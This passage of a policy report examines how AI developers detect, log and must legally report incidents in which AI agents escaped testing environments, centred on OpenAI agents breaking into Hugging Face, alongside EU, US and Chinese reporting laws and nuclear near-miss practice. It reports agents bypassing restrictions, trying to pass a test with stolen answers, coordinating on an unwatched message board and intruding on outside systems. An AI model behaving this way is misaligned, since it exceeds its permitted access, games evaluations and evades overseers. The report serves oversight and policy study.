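Precision depends heavily on how common the bad behaviour is, and Sheahan's test set deliberately contained more of it than real traffic does. Suppose a hypothetical monitor catches 90% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In a test set of 1,000 conversations, half of them bad, it raises 450 correct alerts and 25 false ones, so its precision is about 95%. In a million real conversations, of which one in 1,000 is bad, the same monitor raises 900 correct alerts and 49,950 false ones, so its precision is less than 2%.

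Developers handle large volumes of transcripts by filtering them in stages. Anthropic, for example, cut 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Even if Claude had flagged only one in 1,000 of those for human review, people would have had 9,200 transcripts to read. At ten minutes each, that is more than nine months' work for one person.

A stricter filter reduces this work but discards more real cases. Checking a random sample of the discarded transcripts can still leave many incidents undetected. If reviewers read 3,000 and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 contains an incident. Among the roughly 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan set aside, that would still allow for up to 472,000 incidents. For very rare failures, planting known examples and counting how many the filter catches is more informative, but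 this works only for failures that somebody can imagine. The uncertainty exists in practice too. Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

### How long to keep the logs

The detection lags from 2026 give a rough idea of how long developers need to keep logs. Six incidents have usable dates, and the table shows how many would still have been in the logs on the day the developer or testing company recognised them.

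| Logs deleted after | Incidents still in the logs |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 of 6 |
| 90 days | 2 to 5 of 6 |
| 180 days | 5 of 6 |
| 1 year | 6 of 6 |

Under a 30-day rule, the attack on Hugging Face is the only one of these incidents for which logs would have survived, and even then OpenAI would have lost its records of the first notes on the message board, from May. A year seems a sensible minimum for keeping logs of agents in training and testing, but it may be too short, because nobody can count the incidents that came to light after the logs that could confirm them were gone.

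Test runs usually raise few privacy concerns, because there is no customer. But if an agent copies a stranger's database, the transcript may contain the stranger's data, and the developer then has to protect that data or delete it without losing the evidence.

Customers' conversations are much more sensitive. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' secrets, and the longer developers store these conversations, the more hackers and litigants can find. One compromise is to keep records of actions for a long time, including times, tools, destinations and agent identifiers, but delete the text sooner unless a monitor or a complaint has flagged it. The action records would be enough to trace most intrusions, but investigating a chatbot that feeds a user's delusions would require the text of the conversations.

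OpenAI's user-response method covers only people whose settings let the company use their conversations to improve its models. This is a reasonable protection, but failures that mainly affect privacy-conscious users, or business customers whose contracts rule out such use, could go unnoticed for longer.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI's framework, introduced in September 2026, covers the last step, which is publishing what a developer has found internally. It applies to misalignment, and the published cases show that OpenAI interprets this broadly. They include invented citations, so a case can qualify without a break-in or an identifiable victim. OpenAI rates the severity of each case itself and, because the framework is voluntary, also decides which cases to publish and when.

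What a company discloses can depend on what it counts as misalignment. Sheahan treats the possible romance scam as human misuse, not model misbehaviour, although ChatGPT wrote the message. As described earlier, Anthropic and Google also struggled to apply the label to their own break-ins or rejected it. A company that discloses only misalignment has to decide what caused an incident before it knows whether to publish, when it is most likely to get the cause wrong. The federal definition of a control incident is easier to apply early because it depends on whether anybody instructed the agent to act, not on why the agent acted.

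Outsiders cannot compare one company's "critical" rating with another's, or with a seven on the scale that OpenAI's judges use, until developers agree on a common score. Dates are more useful for now, because anyone can use them to work out how long a developer took to notice a failure.

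## Legal duties to report

OpenAI's framework lets OpenAI decide what the public learns, but several governments have passed laws that limit that choice. The European Union, California and China already have reporting duties that cover AI developers, and New York and Illinois will add theirs at the start of 2027. These laws barely applied to the agent incidents of 2026. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that no breakout so far has clearly met the reporting threshold in the state laws, and lawyers disagree about whether the European duty applied to the attack on Hugging Face.

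### What each law requires

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | The same | In practice, from December 2027 |
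| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | From January 2027 |
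| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State agency | – | From January 2027 |
| China, generative AI measures | Providers of services to the public | Illegal content or illegal use | Promptly | The relevant authorities | – | Yes |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not impose fines until August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission's AI Office can also order corrective measures and, in serious cases,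 ask a company to withdraw a model.

The Act does not define an "undue" delay. The general-purpose AI code of practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. After learning of an incident, signatories send a first report within two days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. OpenAI signed in 2025. On July 20, it connected the Hugging Face break-in to its own test, so the first report was due by July 25 if the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach.

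The code also goes further than the Act on near misses. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Act never mentions them, but the code mentions them three times. Developers must consider near misses when they identify risks, and a serious enough near miss can oblige them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model. A signatory must therefore track near misses but need not report them. The code lists public forums and software repositories among the places developers may monitor for signs of trouble, which is relevant to OpenAI's case because its agents spent several weeks on a public wiki.

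Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or built into medical devices. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report any other incident that qualifies. But the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Article 73 will therefore have little practical effect before those dates. Forkast attributes the delay mainly to slow preparation by governments. By June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that would supervise the Act.

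The delay doesn't affect Article 55, because the amendments rolled back nothing that already applied, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. But a new provision in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes where some reports will go. Providers of certain high-risk systems, including those built into very large online platforms, will report to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to the national authority. For these systems, the AI Office can also inspect premises and order a company to keep its data and documents. An order to keep data could matter a great deal if a company would otherwise delete its logs after 30 days.

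In the United States, California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. All of them must report, but the fines apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York planned its own threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Its legislature then adopted California's definition, as did Illinois, so a developer unsure whether an incident must be reported faces the same legal question in all three states. The reports won't be very informative in any of them, because existing laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) observe in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

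In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content, or a user breaking the law with its service, must act against it and inform the authorities. The measures exempt technology that a company has not offered to the public in China, so an agent that escaped from an internal test would probably fall outside them. Separate cybersecurity rules require reports within hours, but they bind the operator of the affected network, which in a case like Hugging Face's is the victim.

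Australia has no comparable duty yet. Its government began planning tougher rules after an OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal, as Information Age reported in November. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI told the government a month after discovering the breach, in an email to a general public inbox. The company has since apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A short deadline for a first notice would have addressed this delay, provided the law covered breaches in which nobody was hurt.

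### The position of the US federal government

No federal law generally requires AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it unless the behaviour also causes a data breach, affects investors or consumers, or triggers an industry-specific rule (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

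Securities law requires disclosure in a few cases. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing only in October, so this rule did not cover its break-ins. Google's parent company is listed, but Google said Gemini's three break-ins had caused no damage, and it would be hard to argue that they were material to shareholders of such a large company. The company also decides when the four days begin, because they run from its own decision that the incident is material.

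Data-breach laws in all 50 US states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal information leak. Federal statutes add similar duties in industries such as healthcare and finance. These laws are poorly suited to the agent incidents because, as Fischer and Presta note, most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. Where personal data did leak, the duty to notify could fall on the organisation that lost it, and several of those organisations had not noticed the intrusion.

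Other federal powers apply after an incident. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company that conceals known weaknesses or makes false claims about its safeguards. Prosecutors have a harder task because the main anti-hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and it is unclear who that would be when an AI agent acted without instructions. Merken and Scarcella suggest that the Justice Department might instead argue that the developer recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct.

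Congress is considering bills that would go further. One would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor calls it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Another would create a duty of care and let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies are taking precautions.

The White House has begun to build a reporting system without a statute. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force unveiled in early October, responded to Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications by saying that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, at its first formal meeting to work out how companies should report such incidents, including hacks and breaches, to the government. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA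 published their guidance, which includes separate channels for sharing control incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

The guidance concentrates on agents that cross a boundary without being told to, while the task force also wants reports of jailbreaks, in which a person tricks a model into misbehaving. A developer could be unsure which office to call first. It could also decide not to call either, because the guidance is voluntary and no federal law clearly backs the task force's demand. The White House has other influence over AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia all signed an accord with it in September that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government.

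### Hugging Face under the European definition

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm.

| Harm | Did the Hugging Face intrusion cause it? |
|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to a person's health | No |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Unlikely: a site that hosts AI models is not an obvious example, and no lasting disruption is known |
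| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Possibly, if the agents reached personal data |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable: the agents broke into servers and stole credentials, but the known damage was limited |

On a plain reading, the case for a duty to report depends on the last two rows. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably would not cover the attack. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding, so they do not settle the matter. More detailed guidance is lacking. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on what counts as a serious incident covers only Article 73 and explicitly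 excludes Article 55.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act applies to internal tests. One exemption, in the text published by Osborne Clarke (2026), covers models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". That description is hard to apply to a company that sells access to its models. A second exemption is more promising for developers. It covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

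OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. The second exemption fits the unreleased model better. The Commission could reply that a test stops being internal once the agents are inside another company's servers, though OpenAI never intended to test them there. It could also point to Article 55, which requires developers to assess systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as its use. That requirement would make little sense if the Act did not apply before release. The Act's wording supports the developers more clearly, but the Commission has the better argument from the law's purpose. No court has yet decided the question.

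OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it did not report two other cases, which involved the German wiki and RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Outside researchers say OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems in May, partly by trying to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. Hennis states that OpenAI filed a report about the wiki, but Euractiv's account is later and relies on the Commission's spokesperson. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty fairly narrowly. A narrow interpretation is easy to defend under the definition above, because neither filling a disused wiki with agents' messages nor merely probing a registry is obviously serious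 harm to property.

### Hugging Face under California's definition

SB 53 also lists four kinds of event, and a developer has to report if any one of them occurs.

| Event | Did it happen at Hugging Face? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No: the law sets the level at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
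| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | No: OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Disputed |

The fourth event is the only one that does not require harm, but it comes with conditions. Arnold and Llerena went through each of them in the week after OpenAI's disclosure.

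For the reporting duty to apply, the agents must have used deception against OpenAI. They bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which might count as deception. But they might simply have used every available means to solve the task, without hiding anything. The agents' improvised message board, which came to light later, strengthens the case that they subverted controls, but using a channel that nobody was watching is not quite deception.

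The deception also had to occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. It probably did, since OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skills on set tasks in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company.

Finally, the incident had to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy. A model that can hack on its own is more dangerous than one that can't, but the same could be said of most improvements in capability. An intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries is far less severe than the mass casualties the law describes.

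California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This is unsurprising, because three of the law's four categories require that someone was hurt, and the fourth applies only if all its conditions are met. But a developer often cannot tell in the first days whether an agent was deceptive or what its behaviour implies about catastrophic risk. OpenAI needed weeks to reconstruct what had happened, and Anthropic changed its mind about the cause of its own break-ins. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports exist to produce this kind of information, so the law should not require a company to have it before a report is due.

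### What the AI Office has found so far

The AI Office has published no findings, but its inquiry has gone further than any American state's, because the EU can compel companies to answer questions even when it is unclear whether they had to report.

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. New procedural rules that took effect on August 10 govern how the Commission gains access to a model, appoints independent experts and hears a company's response before fining it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. On October 9 the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control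 of models, according to the Commission's page about the panel.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot escape.

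In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and with a legal duty to report in force, the Commission still had to ask how many incidents had occurred.

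*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Under that theory, the Commission would not need to settle what counts as a serious incident, because the duty to assess and reduce risks is separate from the duty to report. The exemption for testing could still apply, however.

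Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that companies can be fined for giving the Commission incomplete or misleading replies. The Commission therefore has some leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic even if it eventually concludes that neither owed it a report.

### Harm or behaviour as the trigger

Most of these laws require a report only after harm has occurred. The case for this is that outsiders can verify harm, companies and courts already know how to argue about it, and serious harm is rare enough for a small agency to investigate every report. A narrow duty also costs companies less and exposes fewer of their secrets. The federal guidance instead bases reporting on what an agent did.

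The nine incidents, or groups of incidents, in the earlier table of detection times provide a rough test.

| Trigger | How many of the nine would qualify |
|---|---|
| Critical safety incident (California, New York, Illinois) | None clearly |
| Serious incident (EU) | None clearly; Hugging Face arguably |
| An agent enters an outside organisation's computers without permission | 5 |
| Control incident (US guidance) | Up to 9, depending on what is "significant" |

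The third trigger, which is hypothetical, would cover Hugging Face, both Anthropic entries, Gemini and the Medicare portal, but not the wiki, the cryptocurrency wallet, the police tip or the visa forms.

In this sample, triggers based on harm would have given almost no warning. Arnold and Llerena go further, arguing that a law confined to mass casualties or enormous damage would give governments only information they would have anyway. This is slightly too strong, because a power failure would be public, but its cause might not be. A mandatory report could reveal that an AI agent was responsible, though only after the power had failed.

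Harm can also be less clear than it seems. Specialists in EU law disagree about whether one of the best-documented hacks of the year caused "serious harm to property". When a chatbot user develops delusions, the harm may be obvious, but the chatbot's part in it is not. Triggers based on behaviour can be precise. Software can check within seconds whether an agent connected to an address outside its permitted list, although it is hard to establish whether an agent deceived its developer. The only part of California's definition based on behaviour happens to be the most obscure. A deadline works best when it starts from a fact that the developer can check on the day, whether that fact concerns an injury or a network connection.

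A more serious objection is that regulators could receive too many reports to handle. Johnson reported that many researchers at the leading companies think there may have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes over the summer. The EU's enforcement unit had 36 staff in August, according to The Next Web. Suppose a broad trigger produced 2,000 reports a year, and each took two working days to read, check and follow up. At 220 working days a year, that would occupy about 18 people, or half the unit, before anyone had investigated any case in depth. Important reports could easily go unread, much as OpenAI's early alerts led nowhere inside the company.

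Arnold and Llerena would use light reports for a wide range of events, including unexpected behaviour, security failures and signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities. They would keep the narrow definitions in today's laws for more demanding disclosures. Companies could report many of the lesser events periodically and in aggregate. A regulator would then see if minor escapes were increasing without having to open a file on each one.

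No regulator has yet published figures that would help settle the argument. Neither the AI Office nor California has released a total of the reports it has received. The Hugging Face filing is the only one discussed here that anyone has publicly confirmed. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised annual summary from January 2027. If the state's reporting threshold is as high as it looks, the first summary may contain little, and readers won't be able to tell whether few serious incidents happened or the law was too narrow to capture them.

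A broader trigger would not have shortened the longest delays of 2026 either, because most of the lost time came before the reporting deadlines began to run. California's deadline starts at discovery, and the code's starts when a company becomes aware. A duty that begins with discovery can also discourage a company from looking for incidents, since a developer that doesn't search its transcripts discovers nothing in them that it must report. Arnold and Llerena make a related point about risk assessments. If a finding triggers a report but the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the easiest way to comply is to assess less.

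## Near misses and peer inspection in nuclear safety

American nuclear plants must report many events in which nobody was hurt. Most AI laws do not yet require such reports. The nuclear rules took their present form after an accident that lessons from an earlier near miss could have prevented.

On September 24, 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then failed to close, letting water escape. Emergency pumps came on to replace it, but the operators saw a gauge rising, apparently concluded that the system had plenty of water, and cut the pumps back. After about 20 minutes they stopped the leak by closing a second valve behind the first. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and there were no serious consequences.

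On March 28, 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators again cut back the emergency water, this time from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours, and much of the core was severely damaged. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had left the emergency pumps running.

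### Where the warning stopped

Davis-Besse's owner reported the stuck valve to the Chicago office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to an early NRC notice. The NRC and Babcock & Wilcox both investigated. But the NRC filed the event under "valve malfunctions" in a write-up, when the more useful lesson was that misleading instrument readings had led the operators to turn off the water.

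Several people understood this. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make the same mistake again. The next month a senior engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, called for clearer instructions to operators. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island said this warning "fell between the cracks". In April an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, sent a similar analysis to the manufacturer, which took nine months to reply. Neither the NRC nor the manufacturer told the other plants. Valves of this kind had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the manufacturer had not told its customers about those failures either.

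Three Mile Island was also poorly set up to receive warnings. The analysts who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background, and their summaries could take months to reach the right person. The training department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. When the plant's own relief valve stuck open in 1978, staff installed an indicator light, but it showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent. A year later, the operators believed the open valve was shut, partly because of the light.

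The owner of Three Mile Island later sued the NRC for $4 billion for failing to pass on the warning. According to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, the court ruled that the NRC had done enough by listing the Davis-Besse event in a routine monthly mailing to all plants. On that account, the plant had received the information, but as one entry in a long list and without the part that mattered. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor during the Davis-Besse event, describes how it began almost exactly like the later accident. If the Three Mile Island operators were following their training, as Derivan claims in the title, then replacing the valve would have left the more dangerous fault, the training, in place.

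### Reporting before anyone is hurt

The NRC now requires plants to telephone its operations centre within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event. The examples in the table come from eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, as in force in July 2026.

| Deadline | Examples of what a plant must report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | It declares an emergency, or departs from its operating limits to deal with one |
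| 4 hours | Emergency cooling water enters the reactor, or should have done; the plant plans a press release about a safety event |
| 8 hours | A main safety barrier is seriously degraded; a fault could have prevented the plant from shutting down or cooling the reactor |

A written report on most of these events follows within 60 days. It covers the cause, the safety consequences, the repairs and any similar past events.

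Most of these triggers concern the condition of a barrier, so a plant can usually tell the same day whether it has to report. The words "should have" extend the rule to safety systems that failed to activate when needed. During an event, the plant must also pass on "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". AI developers would have had a lot to report under that heading in 2026. A comparable eight-hour rule would probably have covered the agents that an OpenAI team saw reaching the internet in late May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

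The regulator also limits what it receives. The eight-hour rule does not require a plant to report the failure of a single component if a working backup in the same system could have performed its function. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut back reports of events with little or no safety significance. In 2018 the industry's lobby group petitioned the agency to drop all non-emergency notices. The NRC's staff concluded in 2022 that six could be dropped. They did not support dropping the rest without further study, because losing some notices might "unacceptably degrade" the NRC's awareness of events and make those events less visible to the public. The industry and its regulator have been arguing about the right threshold for more than 25 years, even with far better data than anyone has on AI.

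### Working out how close it came

The NRC has run the Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979 to identify which near misses deserve attention. It ranks events by their conditional core damage probability, the chance that the core would have been damaged given what had already gone wrong. To calculate this, analysts treat the barriers that failed as certain to fail and use ordinary failure rates for the rest.

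Suppose that a relief valve sticks open at an invented plant, leaving two barriers. The operators can close a second valve in time, which they fail to do in one case in 10. The emergency pumps can replace the lost water, and they fail one time in 100. The core is damaged only if both barriers fail:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

The programme counts an event as a precursor at one in a million and as a "significant" precursor at one in 1,000, so this one would just qualify as significant. But the multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent, and a single misunderstanding could cause both. Operators who have not noticed the leak may also think that the pumps are adding too much water. If half of them would turn the pumps off, the result is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or one in 20, which is 50 times higher. In its entry for the real Davis-Besse event, a precursor study from the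 NRC likewise includes the operators' failure to close the second valve as a step towards severe core damage.

The method also works for faults that have not yet caused an event. Suppose a backup pump is broken for three months before anyone notices, with a 10% chance that it is needed in that time. If the other pump fails 2% of the time and the last resort fails 5% of the time, the chance of core damage during those months is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 10,000. With a working pump it would have been about one in 500,000, so nearly all of the risk comes from the broken pump.

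### The same sum for an AI agent

On May 8, 2026, one of OpenAI's agents tried to reach the internet through a store of software packages and failed. This was probably a near miss under the US guidance. To treat it as a precursor, an analyst has to choose an outcome to replace core damage, such as an agent breaking into another organisation's computers. Three barriers stood in the way of that outcome: the network block, the monitors and staff who could stop the run, and the other organisation's own security. If, to use invented figures, these failed 10%, 30% and 20% of the time, the probability of a break-in would be 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.006, which would make the attempt a significant precursor by nuclear standards. Nobody has better estimates for most of these failure rates.

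| Probability | Can anyone estimate it yet? |
|---|---|
| An agent tries to get out | Yes, for one model on one type of task, if the developer keeps and searches its logs |
| The network block fails | Roughly, for known weaknesses; agents also find new ones |
| The monitors miss it | Only for the kinds of behaviour that testers have thought to plant |
| Staff see an alert and let the run continue | No, because there are too few recorded cases |
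| The other organisation's security fails | No, because nobody knows in advance which organisation it will be |
| The break-in causes serious harm | No |

The dependence between failures is a worse problem than at a reactor. If each of the 700 or so agents in the Hugging Face attack independently had a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one got out would be 99.9%. If they were identical copies that all tried the same thing, it could be close to 1%. The actual chance depends on how varied their attempts are and whether they share what they learn, and OpenAI's agents did leave each other notes. Unlike a reactor valve, an agent can also look for a way around the next barrier, so failure rates measured during routine work may be a poor guide to how an agent behaves when it is searching for an exit.

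Developers, unlike reactor engineers, can run the near miss again. They could restore the agent to the moment before the block stopped it, put it in a sealed copy of the environment with the block removed, and repeat the run 1,000 times. If the agent went on to attack a simulated company in 40 of those runs, the estimate for that step would be 4%. The runs would not show how well a real company's defences would hold up, and an agent that recognised the simulation might behave differently. But they would replace one invented number with a measured one, and a large developer could easily afford them.

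*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a way to identify near misses without calculating probabilities. Before release, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that its model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Any event that weakens a claim in the argument would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours of discovery. If the case relied on a claim that agents cannot leave their test environment, a single escape would count even if it did no damage. This resembles the NRC's rule about plants in a condition that nobody has analysed. The proposal's weakness is that the developer writes the claims, and vague claims are hard to contradict. The proposal also concentrates on publicly released models, so as it stands it would have missed most of the agent incidents of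 2026.

### Inspection by other operators

Like the NRC, the companies that ran American reactors responded to Three Mile Island. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It screens event reports from all plants and sends out the important lessons, a job that nobody had been doing properly in 1978. It also sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant, usually about every two years. The teams watch people at work, interview them and compare what they see with the best practice elsewhere.

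INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives, who know which of their peers is doing badly. The companies' mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating also costs money. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO severely criticized the owner's management, which helped force out the company's top executives the next year.

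Splitting the work between INPO and the NRC solves a common problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares nine industries, finds few reporting systems that successfully combine learning with holding companies to account, because people say less when what they report could get them fined. Plants can be frank with INPO partly because it does not fine them, and they take it seriously partly because the NRC has the power to do so. The drawback is that people living near a plant cannot see its rating, and outsiders can't easily check whether the inspectors were too lenient with their colleagues.

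### Warnings between countries

AI developers have no equivalent of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which has given governments a common way to describe nuclear events since 1990. The scale runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Events without safety significance are rated 0. Three Mile Island is rated 5 and Chernobyl 7. An event can reach level 3 because safety barriers were weakened, even if no radiation escaped.

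Countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, in response to the reactor explosion at Chernobyl on April 26. The Soviet government had said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout. Under the convention, a state must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries that may be affected when radioactive material from an accident has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety on the other side. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and supply more information as it becomes available.

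The convention covers accidents that release radioactive material, so it would not have covered the 1977 near miss at Davis-Besse. An international AI alert system that copied it would also leave out near misses. Countries share lessons from lesser nuclear events through three separate IAEA systems, one each for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

### The record since 1979

When the Three Mile Island accident happened, American plants had accumulated 400 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The inquiry into the accident observed that, according to an official 1974 risk study, an accident of that kind should have been expected within that time. American plants have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years. At the old rate there would have been about ten more such accidents, and there have been none. Reporting is only part of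 the reason, because the industry also rebuilt control rooms, retrained operators and modified equipment, though it often learned from near misses what to change.

Performance has continued to improve. In 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors under NRC oversight were in the top category, according to NEI Magazine's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. These ratings reflect only what inspectors found, as Davis-Besse best illustrates, so they are weaker evidence than the absence of accidents.

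The plant had another serious near miss in June 1985, when it lost its normal supply of cooling water and an operator's error and equipment failures disabled both backup pumps. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, the steam generators boiled dry in about 15 minutes and water again escaped through the relief valve (UCS, 2005). Staff restored the supply before the core was damaged.

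In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Over several years, acid in the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick had been holding back the water at full pressure. Staff had seen rust-coloured deposits on the lid two years earlier, and rust had been clogging filters in the building, but each sign had a plausible innocent explanation and the plant kept running.

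The regulator also had a specific warning, because other plants had found cracked nozzles. The NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of 2001, but Davis-Besse's owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February 2002. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, quotes a November 2001 document in which the NRC conceded that the risk could exceed its "normally accepted guidelines" but judged that it was not undue. The owner later paid $28 million to settle a criminal case over misleading statements to the NRC about the plant's earlier inspections.

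Years after workers found the hole, the precursor programme estimated the added chance of core damage at about six in 1,000, which made this one of the most serious American precursors since Three Mile Island. INPO's visits had not prevented the corrosion. The reporting rules depend on someone recognising a degraded barrier, but the corrosion progressed slowly under a crust of deposits, and no single event forced anyone to report it.

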